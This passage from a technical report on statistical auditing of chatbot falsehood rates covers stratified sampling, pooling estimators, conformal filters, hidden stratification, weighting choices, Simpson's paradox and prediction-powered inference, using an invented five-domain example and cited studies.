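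An auditor who publishes a limit for each domain and wants all five to hold together needs the correction. If the auditor instead gives a single verdict, passing the system only when all five domains pass, 299 faultless answers per domain are enough without the correction. A system with one bad domain can then pass only if that domain passes its own test, which has at most a 5% chance.

### The worst of several strata

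The domain with the highest observed falsehood rate tends to look worse than it is, because it ranks highest partly by chance. Suppose all five domains had a true rate of 10%, and the auditor checked 30 answers in each. The highest of the five observed rates would average about 17%. With fifteen combinations of domain and risk level, and 30 answers in each, the highest would average about 20%.

The exaggeration is much smaller when one domain's true rate is far higher than the others'. With 30 answers per domain and the true rates in the invented example, the highest observed rate would average 20.4%, compared with law's true rate of 20%.

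An auditor can check for this bias by drawing a fresh sample from the domain that looked worst and estimating its rate from the new answers alone. The auditor can also use wider intervals. If each of the five domains gets a 99% interval, all five intervals, including the one for the domain that looks worst, should contain their true rates in about 95% of audits. For six false answers in 30, the 99% Wilson interval runs from 7.6% to 43.3%.

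### An interval for the aggregate

Small error counts also distort the interval for the aggregate rate. Suppose the auditor checks 200 answers per domain and finds 0 false answers in casual chat, 8 in current events, 16 in medicine, 12 in finance and 40 in law. Weighted by traffic, the estimated aggregate rate is 2.04%. The usual stratified formula gives casual chat a variance of zero and produces an interval of 1.5% to 2.6%, which misses the true rate of 2.74%.

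The stratified Wilson interval of Yan and Su (2010), in *Stratified Wilson and Newcombe Confidence Intervals for Multiple Binomial Proportions*, handles this case better. It calculates a Wilson interval in each stratum, multiplies the limits by the stratum weights and adds them up. Adding ordinary 95% limits would make the result too wide, since all five estimates are unlikely to be far too low or far too high at once. The method therefore replaces z with a smaller value:

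z* = z √(Σ e_h²) / Σ e_h, where e_h = W_h √(p̂_h(1 − p̂_h)/n_h)

In this example, z* is about 1.05 instead of 1.96, and the interval runs from 1.6% to 3.0%. The interval now includes the true rate, mainly because casual chat adds 0.4 percentage points to the upper limit instead of nothing. It may still be slightly too narrow, because the formula for z* still treats casual chat as having no variance. A sample of 200 answers with no falsehoods is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.5%, which would add about 1 percentage point to the aggregate.

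Software defaults can also change which average the interval estimates. The R function *ci_prop_wilson_strata* accepts weights from the user, but if none are given, it uses weights that make the interval narrow. An auditor who doesn't supply the traffic shares as weights gets an interval for an average other than the traffic-weighted one.

### Borrowing strength from other strata

An auditor with few answers in one domain can use results from other domains to make the estimate for that domain less variable. Statisticians call this borrowing strength, or partial pooling. It is common in small area estimation, where a national survey has too few people in each district for reliable local figures. Language model evaluations have the same problem. In *DEPART* (2026), a study of performance gaps between languages, many combinations of language and benchmark have only one trial.

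Empirical Bayes methods combine a stratum's own rate with a prediction from the other data:

p̃_h = (1 − B_h) p̂_h + B_h m_h, where B_h = σ_h² / (σ_h² + A)

Here m_h is the prediction, σ_h² is the sampling variance of the stratum's own rate, and A measures how far true rates typically lie from their predictions. Small samples have a large σ_h², so their estimates move further towards the prediction. If true rates differ greatly from their predictions, A is large and the estimate stays closer to the stratum's own rate.

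*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on four small language models. The researchers repeatedly drew samples from multiple-choice benchmarks, estimated accuracy for each topic or task, and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full data. On average, empirical Bayes had a 30% lower mean squared error than using each group's answers alone. The typical reduction was 19% with 10 answers per group and 14% with 50. The method did worse on text-generation tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, where it raised the error from 0.0010 to 0.0016.

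A hierarchical Bayesian model jointly estimates the rate in each stratum and how much the rates vary between strata. It starts from priors, which express what the auditor considers plausible before seeing the data. According to *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a paper on educational assessments, this approach generally gives better-calibrated intervals than empirical Bayes because it includes the uncertainty about that variation.

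Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, present such a framework in *HiBayES*. They claim it gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per group and needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Partial pooling does counter the exaggeration of the worst observed rate, but it also lowers the estimate for a group whose rate really is high. Their two examples with subject domains have at least 257 answers in every group, so they offer little evidence about how well the method works for a domain with 30 answers.

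The priors in those examples also assume that domains are quite similar, with a spread between them of around 0.1 on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)). In the invented example, raising the aggregate rate of 2.74% by 0.1 on this scale gives about 3.0%, while the rate for law is 2.2 away from the aggregate. Thirty answers might not be enough to override such a prior, though thousands can be.

In Luettgau and colleagues' first example, the overall estimate lies midway between the estimates for coding and reasoning, even though reasoning has more than five times as many answers, so it resembles an equal-weight average rather than the aggregate rate.

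### How pooling can hide the worst stratum

Suppose the auditor in the invented example uses a prior centred on the aggregate rate of 2.74% and worth 100 answers. This is like adding 100 imaginary legal answers, of which 2.74 are false:

(6 + 2.74) / (30 + 100) ≈ 6.7%

The legal estimate falls from 20% to 6.7%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 12%. The interval is narrower than before but excludes the true rate. If the auditor had set a 10% limit for individual domains, this estimate would have put law within it.

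This error arises because the prior typically places domain rates within about 1.6 points of the aggregate, while the rate for law is 17 points above it. The Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend uses a much weaker prior, equivalent to one imaginary false answer and one true one, and would put the legal estimate at 21.9%. With the stronger prior, even 200 legal answers with 40 false would give an estimate of only 14.2%.

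Using the data to set the strength of pooling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Even if the auditor knew the true spread of the five domain rates around the aggregate, the empirical Bayes formula would lower the legal estimate to about 12.4%. In practice, the auditor would have to estimate that spread from just five domains.

The next table shows both the benefit and the danger of pooling. It assumes 30 answers from each domain and gives the prior the weight of 100 answers. Typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

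| Domain (invented example) | Typical error without pooling, points | Typical error with pooling, points |
|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Current events | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| Medicine | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Finance | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Law | 7.3 | 13.4 |

Pooling improves four of the five estimates. An auditor who wants to lower the average error across hundreds of similar topics may reasonably accept a few bad estimates. But when an audit is meant to find a dangerous domain, the estimate that pooling harms most here is the most important one.

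Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge this limit and advise readers interested in only some of the groups not to minimise the average error across all of them. Their intervals also guarantee coverage only on average across groups. With 20 domains, 95% average coverage could mean that the intervals for 19 are always right and the interval for one, possibly the domain with the highest falsehood rate, is always wrong.

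Another reason for caution is that the method's predictions varied between models but hardly varied between tasks for the same model, and removing topic information made little difference. In effect, the method pulled its estimate for each topic towards the model's general accuracy. That works well when a model is about equally accurate on every topic, but a falsehood audit uses strata because accuracy may differ between topics.

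### Safer ways to pool

An auditor can limit pooling to groups likely to have similar falsehood rates. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, share information between subdomains such as Python and C++ programming, but treat broad domains such as law and coding as independent. They then combine the domain estimates, weighted by real use. In a falsehood audit, tenancy and employment questions could inform each other without casual chat lowering both estimates. This would make the estimates for individual legal topics more stable, but a more precise estimate of the overall legal rate would require more legal answers, perhaps through a larger minimum sample size.

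Risk levels have a natural order, so an auditor can use data from adjacent levels to help estimate the falsehood rate at a level with few samples. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this for ordered categories such as difficulty levels, but keeps unordered categories such as subjects separate. Pooling data from low and medium risk is safer than pooling data from medicine and casual chat, but pooling adjacent levels would still partly hide a sudden rise in falsehoods at the highest level.

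Another remedy is to vary the strength of pooling. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* criticises standard models for using a single measure of spread to set how strongly every area's estimate is pulled towards the centre. Under its adaptive approach, an unusual area's estimate can be pulled less than the others. With only 30 answers, however, it may be hard to tell an unusual domain from an unlucky sample.

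Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also use a set of priors instead of one and report the range of results. In the invented example, a prior worth 10 answers gives a legal rate of 15.7%, while one worth 100 gives 6.7%. A range this wide shows that the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

Whatever method an auditor chooses, the report should include the raw counts and an unpooled interval beside each pooled estimate. A reader who sees "6 false of 30" next to 6.7% can tell that pooling lowered the rate from 20%, and can recalculate the estimate with a different prior.

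## How definitions and weights hide a high error rate

An auditor can measure every falsehood rate perfectly and still publish a report that hides a dangerous domain, because of how the auditor defines and weights the strata. Checking more answers doesn't fix this. The figures below use the true rates from the invented example, so they contain no sampling error.

### Dilution

A stratum contributes W_h p_h to the aggregate rate P, and the other strata cannot contribute less than zero. This sets the only limit that P places on the stratum's own rate:

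p_h ≤ P / W_h

If a system makes errors in only one domain, it can meet a 3% ceiling on the aggregate with an error rate of up to 4.3% in casual chat, 20% in current events, or 50% in either medicine or finance. Law has 3% of the traffic, so the system could answer every legal question falsely and still pass.

In the invented example, errors in the other domains contribute 2.14 points, which leaves 0.86 points for law under the ceiling. The system would pass until its legal falsehood rate went above 28.7%, and reducing errors in other domains would raise that limit. If the developer halved the casual rate from 1% to 0.5%, the legal rate could rise from 20% to almost 32% without changing the aggregate. Removing every false casual answer would lower the aggregate by 0.70 points, while removing every false legal answer would lower it by 0.60, so a ceiling on the aggregate gives the developer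 little reason to start with law.

Setting a separate limit for each stratum solves this problem. With a limit of 10% per domain, law fails no matter how accurate the casual answers are. But a domain can also fail by chance when its true rate is below the limit. Medicine's true rate is 8%, yet more than 10% of the answers would be false in about one in five samples of 60, and in about one in eight samples of 200. Using the same limit for every domain also doesn't account for differences in harm. A regulator would probably want lower limits at higher risk levels, and lower limits take more answers to verify.

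A developer can also keep the falsehood rate under a ceiling by making the system answer fewer questions. A chatbot that refuses every legal question has a legal falsehood rate of zero, so an audit that sets ceilings should also report how often the system declined to answer.

### Guarantees on average and guarantees by group

Researchers have met the same problem in filters that delete doubtful claims from a model's answers. A program splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score. The developer then uses a method called conformal prediction to choose a score threshold from a calibration set of answers with known errors. With a 90% target, deleting every claim below the threshold should leave 90% of those answers with no false claims. The filter applies the same threshold to new answers. If the new queries resemble the calibration set, at most 10% of the filtered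 answers should contain a false claim.

The guarantee limits the aggregate falsehood rate, so it has the same weakness. The chatbot in the invented example would meet a 95% guarantee without any filter because 97.26% of its answers contain no falsehood, even though the figure for its legal answers is only 80%.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, tested a filter that removes claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's short biographies of about 8,500 people with Wikipedia pages. Their target allowed up to three false claims per biography. With one threshold for everyone, the share of biographies that missed the target varied with how many views the person's page had. Their alternative varies the threshold so that the promised share of biographies meets the target in every group the developer names in advance. It kept more claims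 about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones, where the model was less certain.

In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) aimed for a falsehood rate of 20% among filtered answers to medical questions. A single threshold achieved 20% overall, but 27% on questions with a high risk of false claims and 16% on those with a low risk. Risk here means the chance of an error, not the harm it could do. Using a separate threshold for each risk group brought every group to 20% or 21%.

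The gap can be much larger. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) studies a related guarantee, that a set of candidate answers contains at least one correct one. In a simulation with ten grades of question difficulty and a target of 90%, a single threshold produced sets containing a correct answer for 90.2% of all questions but only 57.4% of those in the worst grade. A threshold that varied with difficulty raised the worst grade's rate to 88.7%.

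*Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) tested whether claims given a confidence score of, for example, 80% are true 80% of the time, using biographies of people in 77 overlapping groups based on attributes such as sex. After a standard correction to the scores, the average squared error for one model was 0.00022 across all biographies but 0.058 in the worst group, about 263 times as much. These errors correspond to typical gaps between score and accuracy of about 1.5 percentage points overall and 24 in the worst group. Chance explains little of the difference, although the worst of 77 groups will look bad partly by chance, because a correction that used the group labels cut the worst group's squared error to about 0.006 in the same experiment.

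These guarantees cover only the groups that someone has named. Cherian and colleagues point out that a method can guarantee the rate for every individual query only by making strong assumptions or deleting so much that the result is useless. A poor description of the groups can also produce worse results than a single threshold. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Ye and colleagues set a target of 70%, and a single threshold reached 49.3% in the worse of two groups. Their varying threshold raised this to 62.8% with one description of the questions but lowered it to 45.1% with another. The better description also defined the two groups used for scoring, which gave it an advantage.

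Filtering to meet a strict target also removes a lot of text. When Noh and colleagues aimed for a 5% falsehood rate on medical questions, their filter kept only 30% of the claims, and 26% in the high-risk group. Small groups lose more because they have fewer calibration answers, which forces a more cautious threshold. A regulator who set a strict limit on the falsehood rate in a rare domain might get a system that says very little about that domain.

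### Pooled domains

Limits on the falsehood rate in each stratum do little good if the developer can merge strata afterwards. Suppose a report combines medicine, law and finance into one "high-stakes" group. The group has 15% of the traffic and contributes 1.44 percentage points to the overall falsehood rate, so its own rate is 9.6%. This is within a 10% limit, but a reader cannot tell that the rate for law is 20%.

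There are 52 ways to group five domains, from keeping them all separate to combining them into one group. In 27 of them, no group has a rate above 10%. A developer who saw the results before choosing the groups could pick any of those 27 and report a pass.

Fixing and publishing the strata before testing removes this choice. But the auditor may learn which group was dangerous only from the results. The report can still include groups the auditor added later if it labels them as later additions and keeps the original groups beside them.

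### Boundaries that are too coarse

A stratum can also be too broad from the start. Suppose two-thirds of the legal queries in the invented example are simple lookups, such as the deadline for an appeal, with a falsehood rate of 5%. The other third ask for case citations, with a rate of 50%. The overall legal rate is still 20%, which is far from the rate for either kind of query. The model would meet a 25% ceiling for law even though half of its answers to citation requests are false.

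Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They examined a program that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The program had an AUC of 0.87, which means it had an 87% chance of ranking a random X-ray showing a collapsed lung above a random one without it.

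Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had one. The program scored 0.94 on those and 0.77 on the rest, so its overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The patients without drains were the ones in danger, because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

A second program found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but 90.0% of subtle ones. The difference was statistically significant, but the 90.0% figure is imprecise because only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle.

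Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. In one, experts list the important subgroups in advance and label the test data by subgroup, which is how they found the group of subtle fractures. This works only for groups the experts think of, and new treatments or diseases can make the list out of date.

A reviewer can instead read the errors and look for a pattern. A radiologist noticed the missing chest drains this way. Reading errors takes less work than labelling everything, but the reviewer has to recognise the pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce too few errors to form one.

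The third approach uses a clustering program to group cases that the model represents similarly and compare their error rates. Among the collapsed lung cases, 17% of those in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, the clusters hardly separated the known subgroups. For example, metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

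*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can fail because training teaches networks to ignore variation that doesn't matter for the task, so the feature behind the errors may be missing from the clustered data. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), another study of medical images, adds that the failures that matter to doctors do not always follow the categories developers have recorded.

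Subject labels are similarly convenient for a falsehood audit because a program can easily assign them, but errors may depend more on what the user asks for, such as a citation, a quotation or an exact figure. An auditor could ask a lawyer to list beforehand where errors are likely, then read the false answers for patterns the lawyer missed. The auditor could check whether those patterns also appear in a fresh sample of queries.

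### Omitted queries

If the auditor leaves out law, the remaining 97% of traffic has a falsehood rate of 2.2%, compared with 2.74% for all traffic. This can happen without any intent to mislead. The auditor may have no lawyer to grade the answers, or may discard every answer on which the graders couldn't agree. Both tend to remove the hardest queries.

Question selection can also raise an error rate. For *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) collected 1,500 Arabic questions in 18 subject categories and ended with 827 in 13. They removed unclear questions, tried the rest on several models, and kept the ones most likely to cause hallucinations. They then added some untested questions. As with other deliberately hard tests, the resulting rate doesn't apply to ordinary conversations.

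An auditor who has to omit a stratum can still report a range for the aggregate error rate. Law accounts for 3% of the traffic, and its unknown error rate must lie between 0% and 100%, so the aggregate lies between 2.14% and 5.14%. An audit that omits law therefore cannot show that the system meets a 3% ceiling. The only additional figure needed to calculate the range is the omitted share of traffic. The range is less useful when that share is large. If the auditor omitted medicine, finance and law together, it would run from 1.3% to 16.3%.

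### Misrouted queries

Large audits usually rely on a classifier, a program that assigns each query to a domain. Suppose it sends a third of legal queries to casual chat and 2% of casual queries to law. The legal stratum then holds 2% of all traffic that really is legal, with a falsehood rate of 20%, and 1.4% that is casual, with a rate of 1%:

(2 × 20% + 1.4 × 1%) / (2 + 1.4) ≈ 12.2%

The measured legal rate falls from 20% to about 12%, while the casual rate rises from 1% to 1.3%. The aggregate stays at 2.74%, so neither change is visible in it.

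This classifier labels 97.6% of all queries correctly. Most of the distortion in the measured rate comes from the 2% of casual queries that it labels as legal. Casual chat is so common that these queries make up 41% of the legal stratum, which alone would lower the measured rate to 14%. Missing a third of the legal queries would not change the rate if the missed ones were typical.

Real classifiers can be less accurate. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, a system that sorts the questions of 54 existing test sets by subject, skill and other attributes. Its classifier chose the right subject for 87.1% of checked questions. The paper reports that its results are robust to classification errors of up to 1.5%, far below the classifier's 12.9% error rate on subject.

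To fix this, the person who grades an answer can also record the query's true domain. The auditor can then remove the casual queries from the legal stratum, and the measured rate returns to 20% if the missing legal queries resemble the rest. They may not, because the legal and medical questions that a classifier mistakes for chat are likely to be informal, like the earlier question about mixing a sleeping pill with cold tablets.

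Finding the missing queries is harder. With 200 answers from each stratum, the casual sample would contain only about three legal ones. Each would have to count about 20 times as much as an answer from the legal stratum, because the auditor samples a smaller share of casual chat. A third of the legal estimate would come from those three answers. An auditor could find more legal answers by searching casual chat for legal terms and treating the matches as a separate stratum.

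### The choice of weights

Even when the strata and their error rates are correct, the aggregate rate can fall anywhere between the lowest and highest stratum rates, depending on the weights. In the invented example, that range is 1% to 20%.

| Weighting (invented example) | Casual chat | Current events | Medicine | Finance | Law | Aggregate rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 70% | 15% | 6% | 6% | 3% | 2.74% |
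| Equal | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 7.8% |
| Traffic multiplied by harm | 31.8% | 13.6% | 27.3% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Mix for a law firm | 20% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 60% | 13.2% |

The third row uses the harm weights from the allocation example. All four results are correct, but the last row comes closest to what a lawyer would experience.

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* measured how much such choices matter on real test questions. It drew sets of 1,000 English questions under four sampling methods and scored 15 models on them. A typical model's average accuracy varied by 3.4 points between methods, and one model's varied by almost 5. Model rankings also depended on the subject, with 29.5% of all pairs swapping places between science and the art and sports category. The model that scored best on a test set designed for a legal chatbot was different from the one that scored best on a general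 set. The legal set also required reasoning and free-form answers, so its subject may not fully explain the difference.

Readers can check the aggregate and recompute it with their own weights if a report publishes the weight, error rate and number of answers for each stratum. Some developers may object that traffic shares are a trade secret, but they could publish shares rounded to the nearest percentage point. That would be precise enough for most purposes, although rounding matters more for very rare domains.

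Reporting results under several weightings lets readers see the spread without doing the arithmetic, but it also lets a developer advertise the most flattering row. The auditor can prevent this by naming the main weighting before testing. No choice of weights can correct for a bad definition, however, and a lawyer could not learn from any row in the table that half of the case citations are false.

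### Changing traffic

The aggregate changes when traffic shares change, even if the model stays the same. If law grew from 3% to 8% of traffic while casual chat fell from 70% to 65%, the aggregate would rise from 2.74% to 3.7%, and the system would fail a 3% ceiling.

Growth in casual chat can hide a real decline in accuracy. If casual chat grew to 80% of traffic and the other domains shrank in proportion, law would make up 2%. The aggregate falsehood rate would then fall to 2.16% even if the model did not change. The legal falsehood rate could rise from 20% to 49% before the aggregate returned to 2.74%, and a reader who saw only the aggregate would think nothing had changed.

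An auditor can separate the two effects. With W_h and p_h for the first audit, and W′_h and p′_h for the second:

P′ − P = Σ (W′_h − W_h) p_h + Σ W′_h (p′_h − p_h)

The first sum is the part due to traffic, and the second is the part due to the model. When law grows to 8%, the traffic part is 0.95 points and the model part is zero. When casual chat grows and the legal rate reaches 49%, the traffic part is −0.58 points and the model part is +0.58 points.

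The simplest remedy is to report two aggregates, one weighted by current traffic shares and one by fixed shares from a base year, as statistical offices do for prices. The fixed-weight figure changes only when the stratum rates do. Its weights go out of date, so the auditor has to update them periodically and publish the figure under both the old and new weights for the year of the change.

Fixed weights also don't correct for changes within a stratum. Noh and colleagues calibrated their filter on easier medical questions and tested it on harder ones, again aiming for a falsehood rate of 20%. The rates were 32%, 35% and 23% in the low-, medium- and high-risk groups, even though each group had its own threshold. Resampling the calibration questions to resemble the test questions changed the rates to 24%, 16% and 25%, improving the first two but making the third slightly worse. Cherian and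 colleagues likewise list changing user behaviour as a limitation of their guarantee. The surest protection is to draw new queries regularly instead of reusing an old sample.

### Simpson's reversal

Different traffic can even make the better of two models look worse. Take another invented comparison, with only two domains:

| Model (invented comparison) | Casual rate | Legal rate | Traffic, casual / legal | Aggregate rate |
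|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 70% / 30% | 3.7% |
| B | 2% | 15% | 95% / 5% | 2.65% |

Model A makes fewer errors in both domains, but its aggregate rate is higher because its users ask six times as many legal questions. This could easily happen if lawyers preferred A for its better legal answers.

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), which tests language models on statistical traps, uses the example of a drug that seems to help patients overall but harms them in every age group. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gives an example in which one university department admits a lower share of applicants overall than another, but a higher share of both science and humanities applicants.

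*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports a related case in language models. After models were trained to reduce one kind of bias, their overall results showed no harm to other groups. When the results were separated by context, however, those for ambiguous questions were significantly worse for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, though the effect disappeared in the average, which is closer to dilution than to a full reversal.

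Using the same weights for both models removes the reversal in the invented comparison. With a mix of 70% casual and 30% legal, A's rate is 3.7% and B's is 5.9%. With a 95/5 mix, A's is 1.45% and B's is 2.65%. A's rate is lower under any other shared mix too, because A has the lower rate in each domain.

Even when an auditor applies the same weights to every model, the ranking can depend on which weights the auditor chooses. Suppose model C has an error rate of 0.5% in casual chat and 20% in law. Its aggregate rate is lower than model A's when law makes up less than about 4.8% of traffic, and higher above that share. The auditor can report this break-even share and let customers compare it with their own use.

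The lawyers who use A may also ask harder legal questions than B's users, and shared domain weights cannot correct for that. Giving both models the same queries is safer. This works well for single questions but less well for long conversations, where each user message depends on the original model's earlier replies.

Splitting a sample into more strata doesn't always help. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* also covers Berkson's paradox, in which two unrelated things appear related because cases were selected by a consequence they share. For example, users flag an answer partly because it is false and partly because they read it closely, so comparing models only on flagged answers could confuse a model's errors with its readers' habits. An auditor can avoid this by defining strata from the query alone, before any model has answered it.

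### Too many strata and too few answers

Most of these remedies divide the answers into more groups, which leaves fewer answers in each. A minimum of 150 answers per group would require 750 answers for five domains, but 2,250 for fifteen combinations of domain and risk level. With fewer answers, the interval around each rate would be wide, and a critic could fairly say that many unreliable rates are no better than one reliable rate.

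This objection is strong when every group gets its own minimum sample size, but a report can show more groups than the sampling plan uses. If the auditor is already checking 200 legal answers, reporting lookups and citations separately requires no additional checks and leaves the overall legal estimate as precise as before. The sample would contain about 133 lookups with 7 false answers and 67 citation queries with 33. The 95% Wilson intervals are 2.6% to 10.5% for lookups and 38% to 61% for citations, so the error rates clearly differ.

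Even 30 legal answers could reveal the problem. They would typically include 20 lookups with one false answer and 10 citation queries with five. If both types of query had the same error rate, at least five of the six false answers would fall among the citation queries less than 1% of the time. This is good evidence if the auditor planned the split in advance. An auditor who tried twenty unrelated splits would have about a 16% chance of finding one this uneven by luck.

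Setting a separate error ceiling for each of many strata creates a similar problem with false alarms. Suppose the true error rates in all fifteen strata are within their ceilings, but each stratum has a 5% chance of exceeding its ceiling in the sample. The chance that at least one does is 54%, so a sound system would fail more often than not. The auditor could instead draw a second sample from any stratum that exceeds its ceiling and fail the system only if the second sample exceeds it too. That lowers the chance of a false alarm to about 4%.

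Requiring a second sample to confirm the first also makes a stratum with a high error rate more likely to pass. Two samples of 30 legal answers would both put law's error rate above a 10% limit only 77% of the time, compared with 88% for one sample. If the second sample has 200 answers, the figure returns to 88%, and the auditor needs the larger sample only for strata where the first one exceeded the limit.

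## Resampling experiments: what stratification saves

Auditors can use the sampling formulas to predict how much precision they gain from strata, but the prediction depends on guesses about falsehood rates and graders. Researchers can test a design directly on a dataset in which people have already graded every answer. They hide the grades, draw a small sample under the design, reveal only the grades for that sample, and calculate an estimate. They repeat this hundreds or thousands of times and compare the estimates with the average of all the grades, usually by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the estimate and that overall average. Halving the MSE improves precision about as much as doubling the number of human grades.

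Researchers running a resampling experiment already know the right value, so they can measure things that a live audit can't, such as whether a design is biased and how often its 95% intervals contain that value. But that value is only the average human grade, so the experiment doesn't account for mistakes by the human graders. The result also comes from one dataset and one automated grader, and the savings may be different elsewhere.

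An early resampling experiment is the 2022 machine translation study by Saldías and colleagues described above, in which each document was a stratum. Later experiments mostly build strata from an automated grader's output.

### Correcting an automated grader

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects a grader in the same way as the method for machine-scored essays described earlier, but without strata. The auditor takes the grader's average for all answers and adds the mean disagreement between people and the grader in a random checked sample:

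P̂ = f̄_all + (ȳ − f̄)

Here f̄_all is the share of all answers that the grader flags as false. In the checked sample, ȳ is the share that people find false and f̄ is the share that the grader flags.

Suppose the grader in the invented example catches 75% of false answers and wrongly flags 2% of true ones. It flags 4.0% of all answers, although only 2.74% are false. People check 1,000 answers and find 31 false, while the grader flags 46 of the same answers. The mean disagreement (human minus grader) is −1.5 percentage points, so the estimated rate of false answers is 4.0 − 1.5 = 2.5%.

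The correction removes the grader's bias, however large, because the checked answers are a random sample. It doesn't always make the estimate much more precise. Here the standard error falls only from 0.52 to 0.51 points, because this grader's false alarms make up 1.9% of all answers, so the differences between its grades and the human grades vary almost as much as the human grades do.

A refined version called PPI++ uses a tuning value, λ, to set how much the grader counts:

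P̂ = ȳ + λ(f̄_all − f̄)

With λ = 0 the auditor ignores the grader, and λ = 1 gives basic PPI. When automated grades are plentiful, the best λ is the covariance of human and automated grades divided by the variance of the automated grades, which is about 0.5 here. The checked sample has more flagged answers than the full set (4.6% against 4.0%), so it probably has slightly too many false ones as well. The formula corrects for this by lowering the human figure from 3.1% to 2.8%. The standard error drops to 0.41 points, and matching that with human checks alone would take about 1,590 of them. The auditor has to estimate λ from the checked answers, which reduces the gain.

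### A separate correction for each stratum

Suppose the same grader is worse at law, where it catches half of the false answers and wrongly flags 2.5% of the true ones. It flags 12% of legal answers, although 20% are false, so the legal figure needs a correction of +8 points. The correction for all traffic is −1.3 points, because casual chat dominates the traffic. Applying that correction to law would give 10.7%, which is further from the true 20% than the uncorrected 12%.

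Real graders can be this uneven. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a conversation. On that scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, gave each stratum its own correction and its own λ:

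P̂ = Σ W_h [ȳ_h + λ_h(f̄_h,all − f̄_h)]

Fisch and colleagues prove that in large samples, with proportional allocation and the same λ throughout, stratified PPI is never less precise than ordinary PPI. The two are equally precise only if neither the average human grade nor the average automated grade varies between strata. An auditor can also use Neyman's rule, with S_h as the standard deviation of the difference between the human grade and λ_h times the automated grade. Fisch and colleagues estimate S_h from the automated grader's stated confidence, since people haven't checked any answers yet.

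The resampling experiments tested the method on three datasets, repeating the sampling 1,000 times at each sample size. The table compares the width of the 95% intervals with that of intervals from human grades alone, at the points where stratification improved most on PPI++.

| Dataset | Size | What people graded | Narrower with PPI++ | Narrower with stratified PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seahorse | 2,727 summaries | Whether the source document supports the summary | 10% | 20% |
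| AttributedQA | 1,000 human and 3,000 automated grades | Whether the answer is correct and its linked document supports it | 20% | 30% |
| Galaxy | 16,743 images | Whether a galaxy is spiral | 25% | 35% |

On Seahorse, stratified PPI with 300 human grades gave about the same precision as 600 human grades without an automated grader. The Galaxy result shows that the method works outside language models, but it is weak evidence of how well the method estimates language model falsehoods.

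All three tests used ten equal-sized bands of the grader's score as strata. If an auditor stratified chatbot answers this way, each band would mix medicine, law and casual chat. The aggregate rate would be more precise, but the audit wouldn't produce a rate for any domain.

Stratifying helps only if the grader or the answers differ between strata. In a simulation by Fisch and colleagues with two identical strata, stratified PPI did as well as PPI++. Mozer and colleagues ran simulations covering 810 combinations of grader quality, stratum size and budget. When neither the average nor the spread of the grader's errors differed between strata, stratifying didn't help and did almost no harm.

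### Most of the gain comes from sampling

Stratified PPI uses the grader twice, to choose which answers people check and to correct the result. With a yes-or-no grader, these two uses save the same amount. An auditor could skip the correction and sample flagged and unflagged answers in proportion to their numbers, which also gives a standard error of 0.41 points in the invented example. Adding the correction would not reduce this error, because all answers within a stratum have the same automated grade.

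Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, studied both uses on computer vision datasets. They formed strata by clustering items with similar predicted accuracy, and reported efficiency gains of up to tenfold over simple random sampling. Under proportional allocation, a tenfold gain requires strata that account for 90% of the variance. The domains in the invented example account for 5%, so an auditor should expect a far smaller gain from sorting queries by subject.

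In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) separated the two uses for language models. They used three datasets of human preferences between answers, with 648 to 2,870 items each, and AttributedQA, where 19 systems answered the same 1,000 questions. In most tests, they revealed a quarter of the human grades. The strata were ten bands of the automatic grader's score, formed within existing groups where a dataset had them. One preference dataset, HelpSteer3, had four groups of tasks, which are closer to domains than score bands are.

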